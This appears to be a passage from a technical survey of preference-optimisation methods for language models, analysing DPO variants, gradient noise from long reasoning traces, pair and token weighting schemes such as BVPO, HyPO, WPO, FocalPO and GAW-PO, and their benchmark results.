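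Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to label the preference pairs and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and DPO with a likelihood term peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Importance sampling levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without declining, and χPO also avoided serious over-optimisation. On Anthropic's chat data, GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen one 74.0% of the time with importance sampling, 71.1% with DPO and 67.2% with χPO. χPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, with 6.9%, followed by importance sampling with 6.3% and DPO with 5.8%.

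### Which remedies have been tried on reasoning

Of the remedies with detailed results here, only FPA and the losses Oh and colleagues compared it with, including RPO and DPO-Positive, were used to train models on mathematical reasoning. Jian and colleagues also report better reasoning accuracy than DPO for their method, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty whenever the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's. If the penalty makes the chosen gradient at least as long, a small DPO step can't lower the chosen response's probability.

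The experiments on χPO and importance sampling used summaries and chat. Guo and colleagues trained PRO on chat and general instructions. On a test of graduate-level science questions, PRO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 32.0%, but this shows little about how PRO would behave if trained on pairs of reasoning traces.

Even the FPA experiments used models that write ordinary worked solutions, which are much shorter than the traces of a model such as DeepSeek-R1. Length could be a problem for χPO and importance sampling in particular, because both use the probability ratio of a whole response. Over a trace of 10,000 tokens, an average change of 0.01 nats per token changes that ratio by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. If the trace has become less likely, the extra term in χPO becomes negligible and importance sampling gives the pair almost no weight. If both traces have become more likely by that much, χPO relies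 on its clipping and importance sampling on its cap.

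## Gradient noise from long reasoning traces

Long traces are also a problem for plain DPO. The judge usually sees only the final answer, but a reasoning model can reach the same answer through very many traces. The model assigns a probability to each trace and answer together, and the probability of the answer alone is the sum of these joint probabilities over all traces.

### The loss over every possible trace

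With z for the trace and y for the final answer, the total probability of the answer is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z), summed over all traces z

Suppose a model can write only three traces, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they lead to a given answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, respectively. The answer's total probability is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.62.

Zhu and colleagues argue that preference training should use these totals, because the preference is about the answer, not the trace that led to it. This gives the marginal preference loss, which replaces each response's probability in the DPO loss with the total probability of its answer, under both the policy and the reference model. Nobody can compute this loss for a real model, because there are too many possible traces to sum over. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ traces of just ten tokens.

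Averaging π(y | x, z) over a few fresh traces doesn't solve the problem, because a long answer fits the trace it came from and other traces usually make its exact wording far less likely. If an answer has a log-probability of −100 after its own trace and −140 after another, the second trace adds almost nothing to the average. The estimate then depends on whether the sample includes one of the rare traces that suit the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains reasoning models on experts' answers, avoids the same sum over traces by learning a reward and then using reinforcement learning, which only has to sample answers and score them and so never needs an answer's total probability.

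### Training on one sampled trace

DPO on a reasoning model normally replaces each answer's total probability with the joint probability of the answer and the one trace that came with it, π(z, y | x). *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) points out that this joint probability is a lower bound on the total. The bound can be very loose. In the three-trace example, the log of the total is −0.48, while the logs of the joint probabilities are −0.80, −1.90 and −3.91.

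Much of this error cancels in DPO, which compares the policy with the reference model on the same trace. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the implicit reward is zero for every trace, but it can differ between traces once the policy changes. Suppose training raises the first trace's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.18 and 0.12. The answer's total probability rises to 0.732, a log-ratio of 0.17. But the single-trace log-ratio is 0.34 if the data contain the first trace and −0.51 if they contain either of the others.

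This noise can bias the loss as well as making it vary, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the margin. If the true margin is 0 but the estimate is 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average loss is 1.13 instead of 0.69. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, analysed this effect in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text and whose exact likelihoods are also intractable. They proved that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated margin. Their remedies were to draw more samples and to use the same samples for the policy and the reference model. Single-trace DPO already uses the same trace for both models.

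In reasoning models trained with a small β, noise in the margin matters less than noise in the gradient's direction. At β = 0.01, an error of 10 nats in the log-ratio moves the margin by only 0.1 and changes a new pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.475. The direction depends on every token of the sampled trace, because the gradient of the trace's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. If the policy wrote the trace, each term has mean zero given the text before it, so the variances add. A trace ten times as long therefore has roughly ten times the gradient variance, but the judge still makes only one comparison.

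The single-trace gradient is noisy, but it starts out nearly unbiased. The gradient of an answer's total log-probability is an average over the traces that lead to it:

∇ log π(y | x) = average of ∇ log π(z, y | x), over traces z drawn from π(z | x, y)

When the reference model generates both the trace and the answer, and the judge sees only the answer, the traces in the data follow almost exactly this distribution at the first update. Bias develops later, as the policy moves away from the reference model.

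The single-trace loss also has a justification of its own. If the trace and answer together count as the response, and the reward depends only on the answer, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

π_opt(z, y | x) = π_ref(z, y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Summing over traces gives the same formula for the answer alone. At this optimum, the ratio of policy to reference model is the same for every trace leading to an answer, so the single-trace margin equals the marginal margin. With unlimited data, a policy that minimises the single-trace loss would therefore also minimise the marginal loss. The choice of trace affects how reliably training reaches this optimum.

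Single-trace DPO can work well despite the noise. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to write its thoughts before each response. The reward model ArmoRM scored only the responses, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst of eight responses, together with the thoughts that preceded them. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.4% to 52.5% in three rounds with fresh data, then fell to 50.8% in a fourth.

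### Mixing in a gradient without a trace

To reduce the noise, Zhu and colleagues proposed Bias–Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO) in October 2025. For each prompt, BVPO uses one preference pair with reasoning traces and a second pair that the model wrote with its reasoning switched off. To switch it off, the developer adds an empty trace to the prompt, so the model goes straight to its answer. BVPO computes the DPO gradient for each pair and mixes them:

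g = α · g_trace + (1 − α) · g_empty

For given answers, g_empty doesn't depend on which trace the model sampled, so only the first term varies with the trace. Scaling that term by α multiplies the variance from trace sampling by α². At α = 0.5, this variance falls to a quarter.

This result is correct, but it doesn't show that g_empty is useful, because the proof would work with any fixed vector, including zero. Replacing g_empty with zero at α = 0.5 would halve every gradient, which also cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the noise just as large relative to the signal. AdamW, the optimiser in the experiments, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it would largely undo the halving.

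The benefit therefore depends on g_empty pointing in roughly the right direction. It is biased because it uses an answer's probability after no reasoning, which can differ greatly from the answer's total probability over all traces. It is also biased because it is computed from different answers, which the model wrote without reasoning and which may have different faults. Comparing two such answers to a hard question may do little to train the policy to prefer the better of two reasoned answers.

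### The best mixture

Zhu and colleagues measure a gradient's quality by its mean squared error, which is its variance plus the squared length of its bias. The error is relative to the gradient of the marginal loss. With b_trace and b_empty as the two biases, the mixture with the lowest error has

α = ( Var(g_empty) − Cov(g_trace, g_empty) + ‖b_empty‖² − b_trace · b_empty ) / average of ‖g_trace − g_empty‖²

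Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. With this α, the mixture is never worse than the better of the two gradients. A developer could estimate the variances and the denominator from samples, but not the biases, which are differences from a gradient that nobody can compute. Developers therefore can't use the formula to set α in practice. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5 in every experiment and report no results for other values.

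A special case shows when 0.5 is a good choice. Take a fixed set of pairs, so that only the traces vary, and assume the single-trace gradient is unbiased, as it nearly is at the start. Let V be its variance and B the squared bias of the empty-trace gradient. The formula reduces to

α = B / (B + V)

At α = 0.5, the error is (V + B)/4. This is lower than the error of either gradient alone only if V and B are within a factor of three of each other. If V is 4 and B is 1, the errors are 4 for the trace gradient, 1 for the empty-trace gradient and 1.25 for the equal mixture, so dropping the traces would be better than mixing the two equally.

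The balance between V and B is harder to judge for batches. If a batch averages 128 pairs with independent traces, V falls to 1/128 of its value for a single pair, but B doesn't fall if the biases point the same way. An equal mixture would then be best only if the trace variance of a single pair were about 128 times B.

The theory also includes a convergence bound for plain stochastic gradient descent. The bound has a floor equal to the squared bias plus η · L times the variance, where η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. When η · L = 1, the α that minimises mean squared error also minimises this floor. At lower learning rates, variance adds less to the floor, so a larger α minimises it. The bound does not strictly cover the experiments, which use AdamW.

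### What BVPO achieved

The experiments used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the DeepSeek-R1 family. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, each model wrote five responses with a trace and five without. ArmoRM scored the final answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each set of five formed a pair.

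Training made one pass through the data, with sequences limited to 4,096 tokens. GPT-4o judged the models' final answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with reasoning on and off. The table gives win rates (corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2) and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, all as percentages.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard, reasoning on | AlpacaEval 2, reasoning on | Arena-Hard, reasoning off | AlpacaEval 2, reasoning off | Mathematics |
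|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 4.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 44.7 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 5.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| 1.5B | BVPO | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 48.7 |
| 7B | None | 16.3 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 60.5 |
| 7B | DPO | 19.1 | 20.4 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 61.0 |
| 7B | BVPO | 24.2 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 62.3 |
| 8B | None | 65.4 | 39.6 | 65.2 | 31.8 | 74.7 |
| 8B | DPO | 68.7 | 44.3 | 61.6 | 40.0 | 75.2 |
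| 8B | BVPO | 71.5 | 45.9 | 66.8 | 48.4 | 76.1 |

BVPO did best in every column. It also beat SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, on all of these measures.

The paper highlights a 4.0-point gain in mathematics for the smallest model, even though the training data were general conversation. Plain DPO accounts for 3.1 of those points. Across the three models, BVPO led DPO in mathematics by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The lead was largest on the 2024 AIME, but BVPO scored slightly lower than DPO on MATH-500 with all three models.

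Some of BVPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 came from longer answers. With reasoning on, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with BVPO beat the one trained with DPO by 7.8 points in raw win rate and by 5.1 points after correcting for length.

### Whether lower variance explains the gain

Zhu and colleagues inferred gradient variance from the models' outputs rather than measuring it during training. They sampled five responses per question with reasoning on and off, and compared how much the log-probabilities and lengths varied. With reasoning on, log-probability variance was 10.2 times as large for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.7 times for the 1.5-billion and 1.2 times for the 8-billion. Length variance was 2.9, 1.3 and 1.1 times as large, respectively.

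The traces seem to be the main source of this variation. They made up 55% to 64% of the tokens, and each trace token was harder to predict than each answer token. But a large spread in log-probability doesn't imply an equally large spread in the gradient. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same trace, so at the start of training this spread disappears from the margin. Measuring the spread in the gradient would require computing the gradient for several traces per prompt and comparing the results.

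The results across models give the variance explanation some support. With reasoning on, BVPO led DPO on Arena-Hard by 5.1 points for the model with the largest variance ratio, 3.6 for the next and 2.8 for the model with the smallest. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the order of the last two reverses on AlpacaEval 2.

The extra data could also explain the gain. BVPO learned from two ArmoRM-judged pairs per prompt and DPO from one. Half of BVPO's pairs also trained the model directly for use with reasoning off, and its average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was larger in that mode, at 5.4 points compared with 2.7 with reasoning on. With reasoning off, trace-only DPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 65.2% to 61.6%, while BVPO raised it.

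Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* that training without traces can also improve a model's performance with them. They trained the same 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, with reasoning switched off. When tested with reasoning on, the smaller model's average over six benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 29.2% and the larger one's from 42.2% to 47.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with traces, given the same computation, reached only 25.3% and 43.0%. These results make it plausible that BVPO's gain came from the same kind of transfer, but they don't show it, because the experiments used checkable rewards instead of preferences.

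Training on chat preferences can also produce large gains without any traces. *Thinking LLMs* compares a model trained to answer directly with one trained to write thoughts, using the same judge, data and loss. The direct model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.9% to 48.4%, while the model that wrote thoughts reached 52.5%.

BVPO has no such comparison. Training on the no-trace pairs alone (α = 0) would show how much they contribute. Giving DPO two trace pairs per prompt would match the number of judgements. If BVPO still outperformed both, the mixture itself would be the likely cause. The 8-billion-parameter results are also harder to interpret because the hyperparameter search chose β = 0.1 for BVPO and β = 0.01 for DPO.

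### Averaging several traces in a judge

Averaging over traces is more practical for a generative judge than for a policy. The judge's verdict can be a single word, and almost any trace gives that word a reasonable probability, so a few traces are enough for a useful estimate.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, use this property in a method called BTPO. The judge writes its thoughts about one response, then gives a probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. With p as the average of that probability over all possible thoughts,

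P(chosen preferred to rejected) = p_chosen / ( p_chosen + p_rejected )

BTPO estimates each p by averaging the "Yes" probabilities from four sampled thoughts, and it weights each thought's contribution to the gradient by that thought's share of the total. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, p is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. BTPO then multiplies the whole update for a pair by the judge's current probability of ranking that pair wrongly.

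With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, BTPO correctly ranked 70.5% of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and 81.6% of mathematics pairs, compared with 69.2% and 77.2% for an ordinary reward model without thoughts. BTPO's accuracy fell to 59.1% and 62.1% without the multiplier for wrongly ranked pairs, so its success depends heavily on how it weights pairs. Feng and colleagues did not test whether four thoughts work better than one.

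Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, train a judge with two parts. One part writes a trace comparing the responses, and the other reads the trace and gives each response a numerical score. The ideal objective is the logarithm of the judge's average probability, across traces, for the correct ranking. They instead maximise the average of the logarithm, which is never higher and is easy to estimate from samples. If the judge gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.8 with one trace and 0.2 with another, the ideal value is −0.69 and the substitute is −0.92.

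Reinforcement learning trains the part that writes traces. The reward for each trace is the log-probability of the correct ranking minus the average of that log-probability over several traces for the same prompt, much as in GRPO.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the method reached an average rank correlation of 0.712 with the correct rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. A reward model without traces reached 0.673. A two-part judge whose trace writer had a separate reward reached 0.706, so training both parts for the same goal added little on this measure. On safety prompts, the reward model without traces scored higher, 0.929 to 0.850.

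Neither paper repeats BVPO's experiments, and their methods don't transfer directly to a policy's preference loss. A policy has to assign a probability to an answer hundreds of tokens long, and a few fresh traces would give a very poor estimate of that probability.

### Less noise and over-optimisation

Zhu and colleagues did not measure over-optimisation against ArmoRM. They report neither the trained policies' ArmoRM scores nor their KL divergence from the starting models, and they give benchmark results only for the end of training. They did not use GPT-4o to choose the pairs, so the higher win rates are some evidence that the answers really improved. But results from the end of training can't show whether quality peaked earlier or would have fallen with more training. Stopping after one pass does not guarantee that a policy avoids over-optimisation, since many of Rafailov and colleagues'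 DPO policies peaked well before completing one.

There is also no reason to expect lower variance to prevent over-optimisation, because it makes each update follow the preference data more faithfully, including any mistakes. If ArmoRM gives high scores to confident wrong answers, a less noisy gradient moves the policy towards them more steadily. Both halves of BVPO's data rely on ArmoRM, so the no-trace pairs can't correct its biases. BVPO also keeps the DPO loss, which can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. It doesn't address gradient spikes caused by particular pairs rather than by the choice of trace.

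## How the loss weights each preference pair

How strongly a particular pair pulls on the policy depends on a weight built into the DPO loss. With m for the margin, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model's share of the margin is constant, so the gradient of m is β · (g_c − g_r), where g_c and g_r are again the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the pair's update is

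β · σ(−m) · ( g_c − g_r )

The weight σ(−m) is the probability, according to the policy's implicit rewards, that a judge would prefer the rejected response. It is 0.98 at a margin of −4, 0.50 at 0 and 0.02 at 4. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.50, so the first update weights all pairs equally. The weights diverge later, as training raises most margins and, through shared parameters, pushes some below zero.

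Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate. Without the weight, the update never weakens, so training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response however unlikely it has become.

The weight also makes training uneven. If a batch has 90 settled pairs with a margin of 4 and 10 pairs with a margin of −4, the settled pairs take 90% of the computation but have only 14% of the total weight. Each of the other 10 has 55 times the weight of a settled pair.

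Some of those ten may have the wrong label. If the rest of the data teaches the policy to prefer accurate answers, a pair that marks an inaccurate answer as chosen gets a negative margin, and its weight rises towards 1. A difficult but correctly labelled pair also gets a negative margin and a high weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures agreement between policy and label with tanh(m/2), which is −0.96 at a margin of −4. This equals 1 − 2 · σ(−m), where σ(−m) is the weight, so on its own it can't separate the two cases either.

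A smaller β keeps the weights closer together because the two log-ratios must differ by more to produce the same margin. For example, a margin of 4 requires a difference of 40 nats at β = 0.1 and 400 nats at β = 0.01.

### When the weight fades too early

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, describe a problem with pairs on which the reference model prefers the rejected response. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one a model's gap. The margin is then

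m = β · ( policy gap − reference gap )

Suppose β = 1, the reference gap is −5 and the policy gap is −1. The reference model was 148 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and the policy is still 2.7 times as likely. But the margin is 4, so the weight is about 0.02 and the pair now has almost no effect on the update. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

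The proposed fix, HyPO, replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative. In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight rises to 0.73, about 40 times its DPO value. Pairs on which the reference model favours the chosen response keep their DPO weight.

The cleanest test trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B base model with DPO and with HyPO, using identical settings. The HyPO policy gave the chosen response the higher probability on 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a better reference model and requires a larger margin from every pair. On two Llama-3 models, that version averaged a win rate of 41.0%, compared with 36.8% for the clipping alone and 32.1% for DPO.

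Whether the weight fades too early depends on the goal. If 73% of judges prefer the chosen response, the KL-regularised optimum has a margin of 1, which in the example means a policy gap of −4. If the goal is to reach that optimum, a policy with a gap of −1 has already moved too far, and the small weight is correct. HyPO in effect drops the pull towards the reference model on these pairs. That may improve the answers, but it also removes protection against wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify a labelling error when the reference model rightly disagrees with the label.

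The gap also depends on length, because each extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If each token lowers it by 1 nat, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 have a gap of −100, whatever their quality. Even with a reference model that had already been through preference training, about 45% of the training pairs had a negative gap. In some of these pairs, the gap is probably negative because the chosen response is longer, rather than because the reference model ranks responses poorly.

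### Which pairs deserve more weight

HyPO increases the weight of pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly. Other methods reduce the weight of pairs that fit the policy poorly, though their definitions of a poor fit vary.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, favour pairs that the current policy might have written itself. They multiply the loss on each pair by a weight for each of its two responses. A response's weight is the geometric mean, over its tokens, of

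policy's probability of the token / expected probability of a token sampled at that position

If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected probability of a sampled token is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing each token's probability by 0.82 gives ratios of 1.10 and 0.12. The division matters because a policy gives low probabilities even to its own responses when many continuations are reasonable. A Mistral-7B model trained with the division had a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.0% without it and 20.6% for DPO.

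Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. The benefit therefore seems to come from lowering the probability of bad responses that the policy might produce.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction for outdated data divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. WPO uses only the numerator, which is enough only if the original policy gave every response the same probability. The objection is sound, but the full ratio becomes extreme on long traces. WPO avoids this by using a geometric mean, which changes by about 1% when the average log-probability per token changes by 0.01 nats, regardless of the trace's length.

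Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, favour pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Their starting point is *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), which reports that DPO corrected fewer than 10% of initially wrong rankings before it began to overfit. If DPO can't correct these pairs, the argument goes, it shouldn't spend most of its weight on them. FocalPO multiplies the loss by p^γ, where p = σ(m), which gives a weight of

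σ(−m) · p^γ · ( 1 + γ · log p )

The table evaluates this at γ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments.

| Margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

FocalPO still gives its largest weights to pairs with moderately negative margins, so it limits DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs without reversing it. It also doesn't specifically target the pairs that DPO failed to correct. The model already misranked these pairs before training, when every implicit-reward margin is zero, so they must be misranked by probability rather than by implicit reward. They therefore have a negative reference gap, and HyPO gives such pairs more weight.

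To test the principle, Liu and colleagues also tried a loss that emphasises misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. The comparison is lopsided because they used an exponent of 1 for misranked pairs and 0.05 for correctly ranked ones.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop the hardest pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the data in half, trains a model on each half with DPO and measures each model's loss on the half it wasn't trained on. After three splits, it ranks the pairs by average loss, keeps the half with the lowest loss and trains on those pairs from easiest to hardest. The six preliminary runs use as much data as three full runs of DPO, so the method doesn't save computation.

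The researchers argue that hard pairs exceed the model's ability and are not just mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This shows that most of those labels were right, but many could still be wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes trained on the same data, and so with the same label noise. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion.

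The next table gives each method's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 beside the DPO result from the same paper.

| Method | Model | DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| WPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| FocalPO | Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| FocalPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Selective DPO | Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 27.1% |
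| Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned base | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The gains are hard to compare because the baselines differ. For a fine-tuned Mistral-7B base model, DPO scored 15.1% in one paper, 20.6% in two others and 22.6% in the HyPO paper. That spread is larger than most of the gains. The Selective DPO paper took its DPO figures from earlier work, and its models tend to write longer answers. The WPO results are the most reliable because they are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points.

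DPO's two scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that the source of the responses matters more than the weights. The 28.2% came from responses that other models wrote, and the 48.2% from the model's own responses, with a different judge. Within the WPO experiments, adding the model's own samples and relabelling the data raised DPO from 28.2% to 44.2%. WPO's lead over DPO shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6, which suggests that reweighting old pairs partly substitutes for collecting new ones.

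The benchmarks also don't show which pairs should get more weight. FocalPO gives less weight than DPO to pairs with very negative margins, while HyPO's clipping gives more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on two Llama-3 models, the two methods had similar average win rates, 35.3% for FocalPO and 36.8% for HyPO's clipping alone, and both beat DPO's 32.1%.

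*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) filters the data in two steps. It first removes pairs where the base model gives the rejected response a higher probability and training on the full dataset widens that gap. It then randomly drops some of the remaining pairs whose margins stay small even after that training. It also mixes pairs with high and low margins in every batch and adds a loss term that widens small margins. Together these changes raised length-corrected win rates by an average of 3.4% on chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

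### What a weight can change

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show how much preference losses have in common. If a loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses, its update on a pair always has the form

d_c · g_c − d_r · g_r

The model and the data determine the two directions, and the loss sets only the numbers d_c and d_r. Both numbers are β · σ(−m) in DPO and 2β · (1 − m) in the form of IPO given earlier. SimPO divides a shared factor by each response's length, so d_c and d_r differ when the lengths do. Some newer losses set them independently. In DIL-BCE, d_c is σ(−u) for the chosen response and d_r is σ(u) for the rejected one, where u is the log of the ratio between that response's probability under the policy and under the reference model.

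The difference between DPO and DIL-BCE is clear when both responses become less likely. In the earlier example, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 30. At β = 0.1, DPO's margin is 2, and its d_c and d_r are both 0.012. DIL-BCE has a d_c of almost 1 and a d_r of almost 0, so it raises the probability of the chosen response and barely acts on the rejected one.

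For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: d_c · |g_c|² − d_r · g_c · g_r

rejected: d_c · g_c · g_r − d_r · |g_r|²

Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When ρ is positive, the chosen response's probability doesn't fall and the rejected one's doesn't rise as long as d_c/d_r lies between ρ · |g_r|/|g_c| and |g_r|/(ρ · |g_c|). In the earlier calculation, |g_c| = 1, |g_r| = 2 and ρ = 0.8, so this range runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the range here, so both responses lose probability. At a ratio of 2, the chosen response gains 0.4 units and the rejected one loses 0.8.

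A weight on the whole pair multiplies d_c and d_r by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. WPO, FocalPO and HyPO can therefore change how far a pair moves the policy, but not whether that pair's own update lowers the probability of the chosen response. The same is true of TRPA's extra weight on correct answers. Preventing the probabilities of both responses from falling together requires weighting the two responses differently.

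Chen and colleagues' reward calibration rescales the two numbers so that their ratio is |g_r|/|g_c|, the centre of the range. It estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer, which added about 4% to the training time of a Mistral-7B model. With DPO, calibration raised that model's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but the uncalibrated run had largely failed, scoring near chance on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. With SimPO, which had trained normally without calibration, the average stayed at 36.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8% to 45.3%. Calibration seems to help mainly when training would otherwise fail.

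### Whether weights change the solution

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that weights can alter the path of training without altering where it ends. The theorem concerns the paper's own preference loss, which has no reference model, but the reasoning carries over to DPO. Suppose a share p of judges prefers one response to another, m is the margin between them, and every comparison of the two has weight w. Averaged over the judges, the push on the margin is proportional to

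w · [ p · σ(−m) − (1 − p) · σ(m) ] = w · ( p − σ(m) )

The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m is zero when σ(m) = p, where p is the share of judges who prefer the first response. The weight w does not change where this happens, so if p is 73%, training settles at a margin of about 1 with any positive weight.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the data are effectively unlimited and cover every possible pair, and that the policy can set each response's probability independently. The weight must be positive and stay the same if the two responses swap labels, and the software must treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

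WPO's weight meets the conditions because it is the product of one factor for each response. Selective DPO's weight does not, because it is zero for some pairs. FocalPO's weight depends on which response the judge chose. With γ = 0.05, this dependence moves the solution in the example from a margin of 1 to about 1.1, a small shift towards overconfidence.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general formula. If q is the share of labels that favour the first response, and those labels have weight w₁ while the opposite labels have weight w₂, the solution is

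m = log( q/(1 − q) ) + log( w₁/w₂ )

*TUR-DPO* (2026) treats weights that depend on the label as a source of bias, but such weights can also correct for wrong labels. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the first response, and recording errors reverse 20% of all labels. The observed share is then 74%, so DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.05 instead of the correct 2.20. Giving labels that favour the first response 3.2 times the weight of the others restores the correct margin, but that ratio is hard to choose without knowing the true preferences.

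Real preference training is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Most datasets have one label per pair, so no finite margin minimises the loss, and training stops long before it reaches any limit. The pairs also share the policy's parameters, so an update that lowers the loss on one pair can raise it on another. The weights therefore affect the final policy as well as how it changes during training, which is why the benchmark scores differ.

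### Weighting tokens within a response

A weight can also apply to single tokens. *PORT* (2026) derives token weights from the bias that wrong labels add to the gradient. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) addresses DPO's tendency, even when the labels are right, to lower the probability of the correct steps in a rejected solution along with that of the mistake.

GAW-PO computes the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and takes its inner product with two other gradients, one for the chosen response in the same pair and one averaged over all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score, s. A high score means that making the token less likely would also make good responses less likely. The token's weight in the rejected log-ratio is

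σ( −s / largest |s| in the response )

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. GAW-PO therefore weakens the overall push against the rejected response as well as redistributing it. When the average weight is about a half, the effect resembles a d_c/d_r of 2. Dutulescu and colleagues tested whether the weaker push explains the gain by using uniform and random weights with the same average. Both did worse than the gradient-based weights.

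The GAW-PO experiments used a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and about 209,000 preference pairs, with texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Over 11 benchmarks and three runs, the average score was 39.86% before preference training, 41.02% with DPO and 41.99% with GAW-PO. The best rival method, which also weights tokens, reached 41.34%. Nearly three-quarters of GAW-PO's gain over DPO came from two benchmarks. Switching from DPO to GAW-PO raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 45.5% to 49.8%, and on LiveCodeBench from 21.4% to 24.8%. It also raised the MATH score from 68.7% to 70.4%, but lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 33.3% to 29.8%, below the starting model's 31.5%.

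The methods differed more when the researchers lowered β from its usual 0.1. DPO did best at 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability by 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, with an average of 47.8%, higher than DPO at any β tested. At that setting, a difference of 400 nats between the log-ratios gives a margin of only 0.8 and a weight of 0.31, so DPO's weighting does little to slow training, which keeps lowering the probabilities of rejected tokens. GAW-PO makes this less destructive. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a lower one might have prevented DPO's collapse at small β.

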